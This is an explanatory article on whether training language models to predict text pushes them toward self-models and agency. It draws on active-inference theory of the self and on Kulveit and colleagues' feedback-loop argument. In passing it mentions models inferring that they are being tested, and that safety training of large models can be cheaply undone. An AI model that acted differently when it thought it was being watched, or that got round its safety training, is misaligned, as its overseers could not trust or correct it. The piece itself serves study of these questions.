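# Does next-token prediction push language models toward a model of themselves as agents?

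## What the question asks and how language models are trained

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers first train the network to predict enormous amounts of existing writing, then train it further into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks. During the first phase, the network has no effect on the text it predicts, but in ordinary use much of its input is text it has just produced. The question is whether training to predict text favours networks that represent themselves as the author of some of the words already on the page, the source of words still to come, and a cause of what happens next.

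Part of the interest in this question comes from theories of the brain such as active inference. In these theories, an organism that predicts what it will sense ends up modelling itself, because its actions are among the causes of what it senses. Language models also make predictions, but how far the analogy holds depends on details of training that are easy to confuse.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

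Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English a token is usually close to a word, while words in other languages are split into more tokens. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein.

A model that predicts one token at a time also gives a probability to a whole text, by the chain rule of probability. For three tokens,

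P(w₁, w₂, w₃) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂),

where the bar means "given". The rule holds for any distribution over sequences whatever. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, draw the consequence that a powerful enough next-token predictor could reproduce any kind of text, including text whose author planned every sentence in advance. So the remark that a language model "only predicts the next token" settles nothing about what the network represents inside.

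Training scores each prediction, usually with the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, this loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In an example from the same textbook, the text begins "So long and thanks for", and suppose it continues "all the fish". The model gives 0.44 to "all" and then 0.77 to "the"; suppose it then gives 0.50 to "fish". The probability of the three-token continuation is 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.50, or about 0.17. With natural logarithms, the three losses are 0.82, 0.26 and 0.69, and their average is 0.59. The training procedure slightly changes the network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) in a direction that would have made that average smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

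Research on this topic often uses two related quantities, surprise and entropy. The surprise of a token is its −log p, so "all" had a surprise of 0.82 and "that" would have had 2.53. The entropy of a prediction is the average surprise to expect if its probabilities are correct, and it measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is 1.21 for the four-word distribution above, and it would be zero if the model were certain of the next token. Real text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. Training can remove only the additional loss caused by errors in the model's predicted probabilities.

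### Real history in training, its own history in use

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, and it produces a base model. At every position in a pretraining text, the network receives the real tokens up to that point and gives its probabilities for the next one. Its own outputs never enter its input during pretraining. If it favoured "the" where the text had "all", the next prediction still starts from "So long and thanks for all". Jurafsky and Martin describe this practice, which is usually called teacher forcing.

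During generation, unlike in training, the system uses the computed probabilities to pick a token, either by a weighted random draw or by taking the likeliest. It appends the token to the text, feeds the longer text back in, and repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end. An unlikely token drawn near the start therefore becomes part of the text that the model uses for every later prediction.

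Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that these two procedures should be kept separate because they fail in different ways. In generation, small errors accumulate. If each token has a one per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error within 200 tokens is above 86 per cent. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) uses the common term "exposure bias" for the underlying mismatch, which is that the model learned from correct histories but must now continue from its own.

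The other failure happens during training itself and bears more directly on self-models. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a small puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and only one reaches a given goal. The model gets a shuffled list of all the links and must write out the correct path. Only the first step is hard, because choosing it requires looking ahead to where each path ends. Under teacher forcing, though, the model gets the correct first step when it predicts the second, and it can find each later step by looking up the one link that leads onward. It therefore learns the lookup but doesn't learn to look ahead, which now helps with only one token. Networks of two quite different designs failed on new puzzles of exactly the kind they had trained on. A variant of training that withheld the correct path and had the model predict several tokens at once fixed the problem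 in some settings. The result shows that giving a model the correct earlier tokens during training can remove a reason to work out later ones in advance. Because the puzzle was purpose-built, it does not show that language models never look ahead in ordinary prose.

G. and Lindsey (2026) go further in *From Simulation to Enaction*, arguing that a network that cannot influence its future inputs has no incentive to model the consequences of its outputs or to recognise its own text. This is a natural first position, but it may be incomplete, because such a representation might improve prediction without giving the network any control.

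### Post-training, and whose text it uses

Everything after pretraining counts as post-training. It has three main forms.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the base model to predict the responses. They use the same cross-entropy loss and teacher forcing as in pretraining, but only the response tokens count towards the loss. In preference training, a person or another model marks which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and training makes that response more probable and the other less probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, something scores them (a person, another model, or a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

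Who wrote the text a model learns from matters most for self-models. In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) organise all of post-training around where this text comes from. They treat the text so far as a state, the next token as an action, and the model as a policy, meaning a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. On-policy learning uses text sampled from the current model. Off-policy learning uses text from any other source, such as human demonstrations, the output of a stronger model, or even stored output from an earlier version of the same model. Supervised fine-tuning is normally off-policy, and reinforcement learning on fresh samples is on-policy. Preference training can be either, depending on whether the pairs come from a fixed collection or from the current model. Pretraining is off-policy in the same sense.

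Any next-token predictor is a policy in this sense, even one that nobody ever runs to generate text. Calling a model a policy is therefore no evidence that it represents itself as acting.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy and on-policy training to two ways of learning chess. Off-policy training from an expert is like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions that a beginner rarely reaches. On-policy reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, where the only feedback is who won, but the beginner faces the results of their own mistakes, which never happens when they only watch.

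Deployment can tie a model's outputs even more closely to its inputs. The field now commonly uses "agent" to mean a language model whose output can call other programs. In one example that Jurafsky and Martin reprint, the model must identify which device besides the Apple Remote controls a certain program. It writes a search for "Front Row", gets a notice that no such page exists and a list of similar titles, and then writes a search for "Front Row (software)", which succeeds. The notice was in the input only because of the model's first search. This is a feedback loop, a causal path by which a model's outputs affect its later inputs or training data. An ordinary chat contains one too, since the user replies to what the model said.

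### One network, many characters

Because the training text of base models has countless authors, a widely held view is that a base model is a simulator. This view circulated on an online forum in 2022, and Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed it in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. Given the opening of a text, the model can continue in the manner of a nurse, a pirate or a rogue computer, but it is none of these characters, and they write that there is no such thing as "the true authentic voice" of the underlying network. The model starts with many possible characters and narrows them down as the text goes on. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions in which the model has supposedly thought of an object. If the model is asked to reveal the object and then made to generate its answer again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier replies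 equally well, so it had never settled on one. They point out that a hidden note naming the object would prevent this. They offer the view as a vocabulary for describing behaviour and take no position on whether the network explicitly represents its characters, so the view cannot by itself show that a self-model is absent. They also apply it only to base models, and allow that fine-tuning may start to blur the distinction between the simulator and its characters.

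### What "self-model" can mean

Researchers use "self-model" and its relatives for several abilities that can come apart.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Stated facts about oneself, which can come from text | A chatbot gives its name and its maker |
| Self-recognition | Telling one's own outputs from those of others | Given two summaries of an article, a model picks out the one it wrote |
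| Source tracking | Drawing different inferences from a token depending on whether one produced it or observed it | A model relies on "blood type AB" in a form if a nurse typed it, but not if the model filled the gap with a guess |
| Self-prediction | Forecasting one's own future outputs or behaviour | A model correctly forecasts that it would refuse a certain request |
| Influence model | A representation of how one's outputs change what comes later | A model asks "Which box?" because the reply will then identify the box |
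| Model of itself as an agent | Source tracking, self-prediction and an influence model used together in choosing outputs | A coding agent discounts a passed test because it wrote the test itself, and leaves a note in a file for a later stage when it will no longer have the details |

Self-description is the easiest of these to learn. A model can learn its maker's name the same way it learns the capital of France, and developers can change the name it gives by changing the fine-tuning data.

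A model could have self-recognition without source tracking, or the reverse. It might recognize its own prose by style and still treat its own guess about a blood type as a fact. Or it might use the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's to identify its own words, without any sensitivity to style.

Self-prediction also has to mean predicting something further off than the next token, such as the end of the sentence or the model's behaviour in a situation that has not yet come up. This is because when a model generates text by sampling from its own probabilities, those probabilities are automatically a perfectly accurate forecast of its next token, which requires no representation of itself.

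If a base model continues "I am a" with "language model", the result barely counts as self-description. The sentence is true of the system that produced it, but under a different opening the same network would continue with "retired nurse" just as fluently. The sentence also implies nothing about source tracking, self-prediction or influence. Even when the character is well informed, what "I" refers to remains open. Shanahan and colleagues list several things that a chatbot playing a threatened machine might try to preserve, including the hardware, the process that serves all current users, and the single instance in one conversation.

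A chess program is nearly the opposite case. It may keep a perfect log of which moves were its own, but the log has little effect on its play, since a typical program picks its move from the position on the board and would pick the same one had someone else played the earlier moves. To choose a move, the program works out how the opponent could reply and what it would then play itself. This search gives it an influence model and a limited kind of self-prediction, even though it cannot state a single fact about itself. If it also had a routine that estimated the opponent's strength from the opponent's moves and ignored its own, it would track sources as well. It would then have a model of itself as an agent, in the sense defined above, but only within chess. This conclusion seems right under a definition based on what a representation does in choosing outputs, though some readers will find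 it too generous.

Someone might find their own old diary, unsigned, and not remember writing it. They have every ability in the table but fail, for the moment, to apply one of them to one text. A failed recognition test is therefore weak evidence that a self-model is missing. A text can also still be good evidence after its writer recognises it. If the diary records that the spare key is with a neighbour, the entry is worth believing even after the writer recognises the handwriting, because the writer, unlike the model that guessed a blood type, was in a position to know.

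Situational awareness is a different notion, which G. and Lindsey describe as a model's knowledge of its own nature and circumstances, including whether it is in training, under test or in deployment. They regard the ability to recognise one's own text as one ingredient of it. A model could still infer from a prompt's artificial wording that it is probably being tested, without being able to tell which earlier words were its own.

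The question is not about consciousness, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be the system. Each ability in the table concerns what a system represents and how it uses that representation, so a researcher can test for it without taking a view on experience. The chess program shows how little these abilities imply about consciousness.

### What would count as a push

The claim that training pushes a model toward representing itself means that the representation lowers the loss, or in reinforcement learning raises the reward, on the training data. In the earlier example, the model gave "fish" a probability of 0.50, for a loss of 0.69. If information about itself let the model raise that probability to 0.80, the loss on the token would fall to 0.22, and training would tend to strengthen the parts of the network that supplied the information. Training would not strengthen those parts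 if the information did not improve the model's predictions of the real text.

A self-model could still arise without a push, as a by-product of something else the network had learned. A self-model's usefulness after training does not amount to a push either. A model that tracked its own guesses might be more useful to a hospital, but using a model does not normally change its weights, so this usefulness would affect the network only if developers used such cases in further training.

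The gain in prediction also has to come from the model representing *itself*. A model predicts text better when it represents whether the author is a careful lawyer or an angry teenager, because they write differently. If the same general ability to model authors handles the model's own text just as well, then training has favoured a model of authors, and the network need not represent that it is one of them.

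## How predictive-processing theories explain the sense of self

Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain's main task is to predict its own sensory input and correct its beliefs when a prediction fails. Active inference adds that an organism can act to bring its input closer to what it predicted. In both, the brain has to model the organism's own body and movements, but researchers disagree about how much more a self requires. Each answer implies a condition that a predictor must meet to benefit from modelling itself.

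### Prediction error and hidden causes

Hohwy and Michael (2017), in *Why should any body have a self?*, begin with a flash of light whose position the brain has to estimate from noisy glimpses. Suppose the first glimpse puts the light at 0 cm and the second at 10 cm. The estimate should use both, so if they are equally reliable, the best estimate is 5 cm. If a thousand earlier glimpses had averaged 0 cm, another one at 10 cm should move the estimate by only about a hundredth of a centimetre. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, determines how much weight each glimpse gets. Hohwy and Michael point out that neurons can do this without using probability theory. A system that keeps its average prediction error as low as possible over the long run will come close to the results of Bayes' rule, at least when the noise follows a bell curve.

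The brain gets only the glimpses, so the light itself is a hidden cause. A generative model is the brain's set of assumptions about which hidden causes exist and what input each tends to produce. It has to include causes that work on different timescales. Rain explains a wet afternoon, and the season explains why wet afternoons have become common. It also has to account for causes that interfere with one another. If the light keeps disappearing for a moment, someone may be waving a hand in front of it, or the observer may be blinking. An observer whose model includes the blinks represents part of their own body, because the blinks, like the light, help explain the input.

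### Free energy and action

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave the theory its best-known mathematical form. The brain, in his account, minimises a quantity called variational free energy:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is the observation and s is its hidden cause. The generative model supplies p(s), the probability of each cause before the observation, and p(o | s), the probability of the observation given that cause. Together these determine p(o), the observation's overall probability, and p(s | o), the probability of each cause after the observation. The distribution q(s) is the brain's current belief about the cause. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the first distribution differs from the second. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The last term, −ln p(o), is the surprise of the observation, the same quantity as a language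 model's loss on a token.

Because D is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprise. The brain usually cannot calculate the surprise itself, since that would mean adding up every possible cause of the observation. It can calculate F, because the formula has an equivalent form that uses only the current belief and the generative model:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

E_q is an average over the causes, weighted by how strongly the brain believes in each. In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022), Friston, Ramstead and colleagues call the first term "complexity" and the average in the second term "accuracy". A belief has low free energy if it explains the observation well without moving far from what the brain assumed beforehand.

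Suppose the light disappears for half a second. The observer initially believes that any such gap has a 90 per cent chance of being a blink and a 10 per cent chance of being a passing hand. A gap this long has a probability of 0.1 if it is a blink and 0.6 if it is a hand. Its overall probability is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15, so its surprise is 1.90. If the observer's belief doesn't change, F is 2.12. Bayes' rule lowers the confidence in a blink to 60 per cent, which reduces F to 1.90, equal to the surprise and the lowest value that any belief can give.

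*Minimal self-models and the free energy principle* (Limanowski and Blankenburg, 2013) describes two ways an organism can reduce surprise. In perception, it changes its predictions to fit its input, and in action, it seeks out different input that fits its predictions. Active inference treats preferences as a kind of prediction. For example, a person's generative model gives a high probability to a body temperature near 37 °C. When the person gets cold, they shiver or fetch a coat to bring their temperature back to what the model predicts, rather than revising the prediction.

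To choose between actions, an organism has to consider observations it has not yet made. The free energy it expects after an action depends on how much it would learn from the action and how well the outcome would match its preferences. For example, a person can switch on a light to learn what is in an unfamiliar room, or fetch a coat to stay at a preferred temperature.

Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, bases this on a more general claim, the free energy principle. A drop of oil in water holds together and can still be measured minutes later, while a drop of ink disperses. Anything that lasts, like the oil, keeps returning to a small range of the states it could occupy. Surprise here means how improbable a state is for that thing, so staying within the range amounts to keeping surprise low. Friston concludes that anything that lasts in this way, whether a virus or a person, gathers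 evidence for its own existence.

### The dark room

An old objection to the idea that organisms try to avoid surprise is that they could apparently do so by staying in a dark, quiet room, but most animals don't. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has recently raised this objection again, according to a 2026 review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*.

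Friston replies, in a 2012 dialogue with Thornton and Clark, by distinguishing H(s), the entropy of the sensory input taken by itself, from H(s | m), the average surprise of that input under the organism's generative model m. Suppose a person's model gives continuing darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the rest equally among ten ordinary scenes. In the dark room the input never varies, so H(s) is zero, but the darkness has a surprise of 4.6 nats at every moment. Outside, where the ten scenes occur equally often, H(s) is 2.3 nats, and the average surprise is also only about 2.3. The person therefore lowers their average surprise by leaving the room. Animals that evolved in caves stay in the dark because darkness is probable under their model.

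This reply is correct but incomplete, because a person who sat in the dark for long enough should come to expect darkness and be less surprised by it. Some expectations therefore have to resist experience. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) allows for this with innate beliefs set by natural selection, such as aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration. The room contains no food, and a person never gets used to starving. The content of these fixed expectations then drives the person out, which minimising surprise alone would not have done.

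Thornton objects in the dialogue that a theorist who can put any expectations into the model can explain any behaviour, which makes the free energy principle true by definition. Friston agrees that it is a tautology but says this is deliberate, and compares it to natural selection, where the fit are those that survive. Clark takes a position in between. He thinks it is an open empirical question how much of the human mind follows from the principle and how much from accidents of evolution and culture. Klein argues in *What do predictive coders want?* that the principle may avoid the dark-room problem only by becoming a highly idealised model that is literally false of real organisms.

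When biologists study natural selection, they test claims about particular traits and don't expect an experiment to refute "the fit survive". Similarly, an experiment can refute a specific proposal about how the brain predicts touch, even if none can refute the free energy principle. The principle alone is a poor reason to think that something represents itself, since it also applies to a drop of oil.

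### Telling one's own actions from outside events

One such proposal is the comparator account, which *Abnormalities in the awareness of action* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 2002) uses to explain several disorders of movement and awareness. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy, called the efference copy. A forward model uses this copy to predict what the movement will do and how it will feel. Before the movement, the brain compares the predicted outcome with the intended one, so it can adjust the command without waiting for feedback. Afterwards, it compares the predicted sensation with the actual one. It weakens the part of the sensation that matches the prediction and classifies it as self-produced, so that changes in the outside world stand out.

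This explains why people cannot tickle themselves. In one experiment, participants used their left hand to move a robotic arm, which made a second, foam-tipped arm stroke their right palm. The researchers secretly added delays of up to 300 milliseconds between the movement and the stroke. Longer delays made the stroke more ticklish, though no participant noticed them. The difference came from how precisely the forward model had predicted the touch. It cannot have come from a belief about who was responsible, because participants moved the arm themselves every time. In the opening section's terms, this is source tracking that needs no self-description.

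Some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force is controlling their movements. One patient said, "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." The patient usually intended the movement. Blakemore and colleagues suggest that the forward model's prediction is faulty, so the brain fails to weaken the resulting sensation and classifies it as coming from outside. Healthy people feel self-produced touch as weaker than other touch, as do psychotic patients who neither hear voices nor feel controlled, but patients with either symptom do not. Patients with delusions of control also fail to make the rapid corrections that depend on predicting where a limb will be, although they correct errors normally when they can see the limb. Because a faulty prediction alone would explain only an odd feeling, Blakemore and colleagues add a second fault, in how patients interpret such feelings,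 to explain the belief in an outside force.

Phantom limbs suggest that people learn their forward models and can lose them. Just after an amputation, many patients feel that they can move the missing limb, because the brain still sends commands and predicts their effects. No movement follows, so the predictions keep failing, and over time the forward model stops predicting movement. Many patients then feel that the phantom is paralysed. A mirror that shows the intact hand where the missing one would be often restores the feeling of movement. If this explanation is right, a model of one's own influence depends on continuing feedback and changes to fit it.

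*Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on part of the comparator account. In two experiments with sixteen people each, participants made a quick pen stroke towards a target on a screen, with their arm and the cursor hidden. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, but the researchers sometimes showed the wrong colour. Participants then rated how responsible they felt for the colour. If the comparator account were right, ratings would be high whenever the colour was correct, even after a miss, because the forward model would have predicted the miss. Instead, people felt responsible when the target turned green, whether or not they had hit it. In the first experiment, the data favoured the goal-based explanation by a factor of about 10¹¹⁶.

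False feedback came only after strokes that landed in or near the target, so participants' predictions may have been too coarse to tell a narrow hit from a narrow miss. But goals still determined the ratings in the second experiment, where Schreiner and colleagues allowed larger errors. Their result concerns how responsible people say they feel, and it does not explain the robotic tickle, where the sensation changed with the delay even though the participant's task stayed the same. The forward model may well filter sensations without producing the feeling of being in charge.

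The neuroscientist Chris Frith, who introduced the comparator account, originally applied it to thoughts as well as actions. Critics replied that predicting a thought arguably already involves thinking it, which leaves nothing to compare. They added that another person can push someone's arm but can't cause a thought as directly, so nobody needs to check who produced a thought. Lukitsch (2025), in *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action*, defends a single account of both. He argues that the sense of agency comes from gradually overcoming prediction errors, as when someone keeps their footing on rocky ground, and that a line of thought can also go off course and need correction. Even if he is right, the critics have identified two conditions for a comparator to be useful. The prediction must be a separate event that comes before the outcome, and something else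 must have been able to cause that outcome.

### Five accounts of what a self-model is for

The comparator works over fractions of a second, but people usually think of a self as something that lasts longer. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that the brain builds a model of the world to reduce ambiguity. As Limanowski and Blankenburg explain his theory, this model is useful only if it places the organism among the causes in that world, so it has to include a model of the organism. The body has a special role because it is the only thing represented in the model that constantly supplies input from inside. The whole model is centred on the body, which gives experience its point of view. Metzinger thinks no self exists beyond this process of modelling.

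Limanowski and Blankenburg restate this theory in terms of free energy. They focus on the most basic experience of being a self, which requires no reflection, and use the rubber hand illusion to show that it depends on inference. An experimenter strokes a person's hidden real hand and a visible dummy hand at the same time, and the person typically starts to feel the touch on the dummy. The seen touch and the felt touch could be in different places, or they could be in the same place, on one's own hand. The second hypothesis is false, but it better explains why the touches coincide, because in ordinary life only one's own body produces such a match between sight and touch. Participants asked to point to their real hand place it several centimetres closer to the dummy than it is, but not all the way there, as one would expect if the brain were weighing the evidence.

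Hohwy and Michael look for the self at longer timescales. Someone who used to enjoy parties but now leaves them early might be becoming introverted or depressed, or the parties might have got worse. To predict what happens next, the brain has to decide between these explanations, some of which refer to lasting facts about the person. Hohwy and Michael propose that the self is the whole hierarchy of such hidden internal causes, from passing fears to character traits. This makes the self more real than Metzinger allows, and it means that people can be wrong about themselves. David Hume looked inward and found only particular perceptions. Hohwy and Michael reply that he was looking at too short a timescale, as someone might notice snow and falling leaves without noticing the seasons.

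One difficulty is that a self-model influences the behaviour it describes. A person who thinks of themselves as generous may start to act generously. Hohwy and Michael retell the case of a woman whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. Researchers showed her right hemisphere an instruction to leave the room. When they asked her left hemisphere why she was getting up, she said she was going to get a soda, and then she went and got one. Hohwy and Michael think this circularity helps self-models become accurate. Children interpret adults as agents with stable goals, imitate them, and so become the kind of agent their models describe.

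Seth and Tsakiris (2018) argue in *Being a beast machine* that selfhood is based on regulating the body. On their account, the brain infers the body's state from internal signals in order to keep the body working. For example, a brain that anticipates a fall in blood sugar can prompt a person to eat before the fall does harm. The accuracy of these inferences matters only as far as it helps regulate the body. Seth and Tsakiris use this idea to explain why people do not experience their bodily self as one more object and why it seems stable over time. *From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* (2026) still describes theirs as a leading account.

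Friston argues that a vegan differs from a virus in having a model of the future, though both keep their surprise low. The effects of an action come after the action, so an organism can infer them only if its model extends forward in time, a property he calls temporal thickness. Such an organism can simulate several futures, each starting with a different action of its own, and select the one with the least expected surprise. Natural selection also selects among alternatives, but through the survival or death of actual organisms. Friston adds that an organism would have no use for the idea of a self unless it lived among similar creatures and had to work out whether it or one of them caused a given sensation. He presents all this as a theory of consciousness, but the truth of his claim about planning doesn't depend on that theory.

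### When a self-model is worth having

These accounts name four conditions, though their authors do not all require the same ones.

| Account | Actions that alter inputs | Ambiguity about what caused an input | Persistence over time | Something to keep within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blakemore and colleagues | Required | Required | Only for moments | Not required; a goal is enough |
| Metzinger | Implied by the organism's place among causes | Required | Not singled out | Not singled out |
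| Limanowski and Blankenburg | One of two ways to reduce surprise | Required | Required, through the free energy principle | Required, through the free energy principle |
| Hohwy and Michael | Required | Required | Required | Only in a link to free energy that they call speculative |
| Seth and Tsakiris | Required, as bodily regulation | Not singled out | A feature to explain | Required |
| Friston | Required | Required, between self and others | Required | Required |

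A predictor can benefit from representing its own lasting properties even if it never acts. Hohwy and Michael's claim that an organism would have no need to posit causes inside itself without action therefore seems slightly too strong. A fixed security camera takes no action, but a system that predicts its images would do better if it represented a speck of dust on the lens, which belongs to the camera and not to the scene. The person in the rubber hand illusion is also sitting still. But a predictor can benefit from representing itself as a source of change only if its outputs affect its inputs.

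Acting on the world is not enough to make a self-model useful either. A simple thermostat changes the temperature it measures, lasts for years and has a range to maintain. It still has no use for a self-model, because it switches the heater off at 20 °C whether the heater or the sun warmed the room. A more advanced thermostat might also have to learn how much warmth the sun brings in. If the room gains two degrees in an hour and the heater accounts for one and a half of them, the sun and other sources supplied only half a degree. A thermostat that did not subtract the heater's contribution would attribute all two degrees to those sources, four times what they supplied. When a change could have several causes, a system needs to track the source only if the answer affects what it should infer or do next.

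Persistence covers two requirements. The causes inside the system have to stay the same long enough for learning about them to be useful, like a character trait rather than a passing whim. The system also has to retain information so it can connect an effect with the action that produced it. The advanced thermostat, for example, needs a record of when its heater was on. In Friston's account, the system also has to anticipate future effects.

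The theories differ most on whether a self needs something to regulate, such as body temperature. Such a need explains why an organism acts, and why it fetches a coat instead of learning to expect the cold. But telling one's own effects from other events does not seem to depend on it. A factory robot could predict the vibration of its own motors and subtract it from its touch-sensor readings, as the comparator does. With a longer memory, it could also learn how its joints wear and how its grip drifts. It would then have the beginnings of a self-model under Hohwy and Michael's main proposal, but under Seth and Tsakiris's it would lack the basis of selfhood, because its predictions do not serve to keep a living body alive.

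## The argument that feedback from its own outputs gives a language model a self-model

A language model has no body, but its writing can end up in the text that it or a later model reads. In *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) argued that this feedback could turn a pure predictor into the sort of system active inference describes, including a model of itself. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) developed the argument later that year in *Predictive Minds*.

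The earlier piece starts from Plato's cave, whose inhabitants know the world only from shadows on a wall. In its analogy, a language model is in a second cave, where it can only hear the people in the first cave talking. Over time, more of the talk is about the model, and more of it is text the model wrote. The question is whether the model could eventually identify which voice is its own.

The argument that next-token prediction pushes language models toward a model of themselves as agents has five steps. First, language models are generative models. Second, their outputs affect the world of text. Third, those effects return as input. Fourth, a system that has to explain where its inputs come from ends up representing itself. Fifth, its predictions start to make the world more like what it predicted. Kulveit and Hadshar rated the second step "confident, borderline obvious", the third "moderately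 confident", and the last two "speculative".

### A predictor with effects

In this argument, each token of training text is a sensory input, and pretraining is a form of perception. Kulveit and Hadshar see little deep difference between a simulator and a generative model.

A language model's input is very unlike a person's, though. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to overhearing conversations that jump every few minutes to a different year, setting and group of speakers. Someone who heard that a woman had drawn her sword against heretics could not tell whether this was history, a fantasy novel or a video game. A person always perceives the world from their own point of view, whereas a collection of texts has thousands of points of view, none of them the model's. This makes it harder for a model to find itself in its data.

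A language model's outputs affect the world. People publish them on web pages, carry out plans the model wrote, feed its text into other software and pick up its way of explaining things. Kulveit and colleagues call every token in a conversation a micro-action. These effects are very hard to deny, but they do little to show that the model has a self-model, since a printed railway timetable affects when people arrive at the station without representing anything about itself.

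### How the effects return

In 2023, developers trained a new generation of a model only about once a year, and that training included little of what the deployed model had done. Kulveit and colleagues expected this to change in three ways, listed from the loosest feedback to the tightest.

| Route | What returns | Delay | Weights shared with the model that wrote the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Web pages containing the model's output, unless developers filter them out | Until the next generation | Few or none |
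| Conversation logs | Chats with users, which developers use to fine-tune later versions | Until the next version | Most |
| Continuous learning | The model's outputs and users' responses, which directly update the model | Very short | Nearly all |

They use "tighter" to mean that the feedback arrives sooner, that successive models share more weights, and that the interactions make up more of the training data. The share of training data matters because a representation that helps with very few tokens hardly lowers the loss. Suppose a model could reduce its loss by 0.1 on every token of its own text by recognising that text. Its average loss per token would fall by 0.0001 if its text made up a thousandth of the training data, and by 0.05 if it made up half.

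Successive models also have to be similar enough for one to identify with another. If developers train a new model from scratch with a different design, its predecessor's writing may be no more its own than anyone else's. Kulveit and Hadshar add that whether the loop is closed depends on what happens outside the model. If one company trains on its chat logs and another runs an exact copy of the same network but throws its logs away, only the first closes the loop.

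### Finding oneself on the cameras

In the 2024 interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan asked Kulveit how feedback leads to a self-model. Kulveit answered that a system that only receives input doesn't need to model itself as a cause, because it isn't causing anything. But once its actions shape its input, it does better if it can tell which parts of that input it caused.

Kulveit's main illustration is a person whose only view of the world comes from the security cameras in a large building. The person can see 200 people on the screens but doesn't know which one is them. Knowing that they are wearing a blue coat might narrow the search to ten. But if they wave a hand, they can look for the figure that waves at that moment. Filan pointed out that the person could instead look for the desk with all the monitors. Kulveit agreed that there are ways to find oneself without acting,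 but thought they would be slower and less reliable.

Waving works because the person knows that they waved, remembers when, and sees the result almost at once. A model whose outputs return through public text has none of these advantages. Months may pass before its words reach a new training run, and the new model has no record of what the old one wrote. It is more like someone who waved last year, has forgotten doing so, and is now looking through recordings in which hundreds of people wave. Unless the text identifies its author, the new model has to rely on descriptions again. The example is therefore a good argument that fast feedback helps a system locate itself if the system also keeps a record of its actions, but a much weaker argument about the slow feedback that existed in 2023.

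Kulveit thinks slow feedback can still help. A model that has read a lot about language models already has a concept of a program that writes text, and in use it might infer that it is one. He told Filan that this would lead many other companies' models to guess that they were ChatGPT, because so much text about chatbots was about ChatGPT. He added that this seemed to be happening. *The Artificial Self* (2026) also describes later models wrongly claiming to be ChatGPT.

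This is some evidence that text by and about language models returns through training. It is poor evidence for a self-model, because the models misidentify themselves. They have learned a self-description from text about a different system, which they could do without tracking any effects of their own outputs.

Kulveit and Hadshar called this step speculative, but Kulveit and colleagues later described greater self-awareness as a straightforward prediction of active inference. These descriptions are compatible, because the step may follow easily from the theory even if it is uncertain whether the theory applies to language models.

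### Pulling the world towards the predictions

Kulveit and Hadshar give an example of how a language model's outputs might reduce its prediction error, as an organism's actions do. Suppose a model finds a very good way to explain a mathematical formula. Many people learn the explanation from the model and repeat it in papers and blogs. The next model trains on these, and training strengthens any computation that produces the explanation, because that computation now predicts the text better. The text in the world has moved closer to what the model would have written. Kulveit and Hadshar stress that this doesn't require the model to have desires or intentions.

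This feedback doesn't require a self-model either. Training on the same blogs would also strengthen the explanation in a competitor's model that had never produced it. Evidence that phrases coined by language models were spreading across the web and into newer models would support the claim that models' outputs influence the world, but it would not show that any model represents itself.

Active inference also needs something to give the pull a direction. In animals, a fixed expectation of a certain body temperature does this. Kulveit agreed with Filan that pretraining provides nothing similar, but suggested that post-training might, by fixing the model's beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan doubted that these beliefs are as fixed as an animal's expectation of its body temperature, because people can undo the safety training of very large models for less than a hundred dollars.

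Kulveit and Hadshar conclude that pure prediction is somewhat unstable, because a model whose outputs influence its inputs will tend to become an active inference system. Kulveit told Filan that the work was partly a response to some people who had begun to base safety proposals on the assumption that language models are simulators. He worried that the assumption would stop being true.

### The objection that language models are passive

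In their 2023 article *Generating meaning*, the leading active inference researchers Pezzulo, Parr, Cisek, Clark and Friston argue that there is a deeper difference between language models and organisms. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, both use generative models but acquire them differently. Organisms learn by acting for a purpose and predicting what they will sense as a result. This gives them a basic understanding of the world and a sense that things matter, and their later knowledge rests on both.

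Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference is mostly one of degree. A language model has no hands, but its outputs change the world, and some of those changes can feed back to it. They borrow a distinction between having a tangible body and being physically situated, which means interacting with some part of the universe. Language models are embodied in the second sense. Kulveit and colleagues expect most of the remaining difference to disappear as feedback gets tighter.

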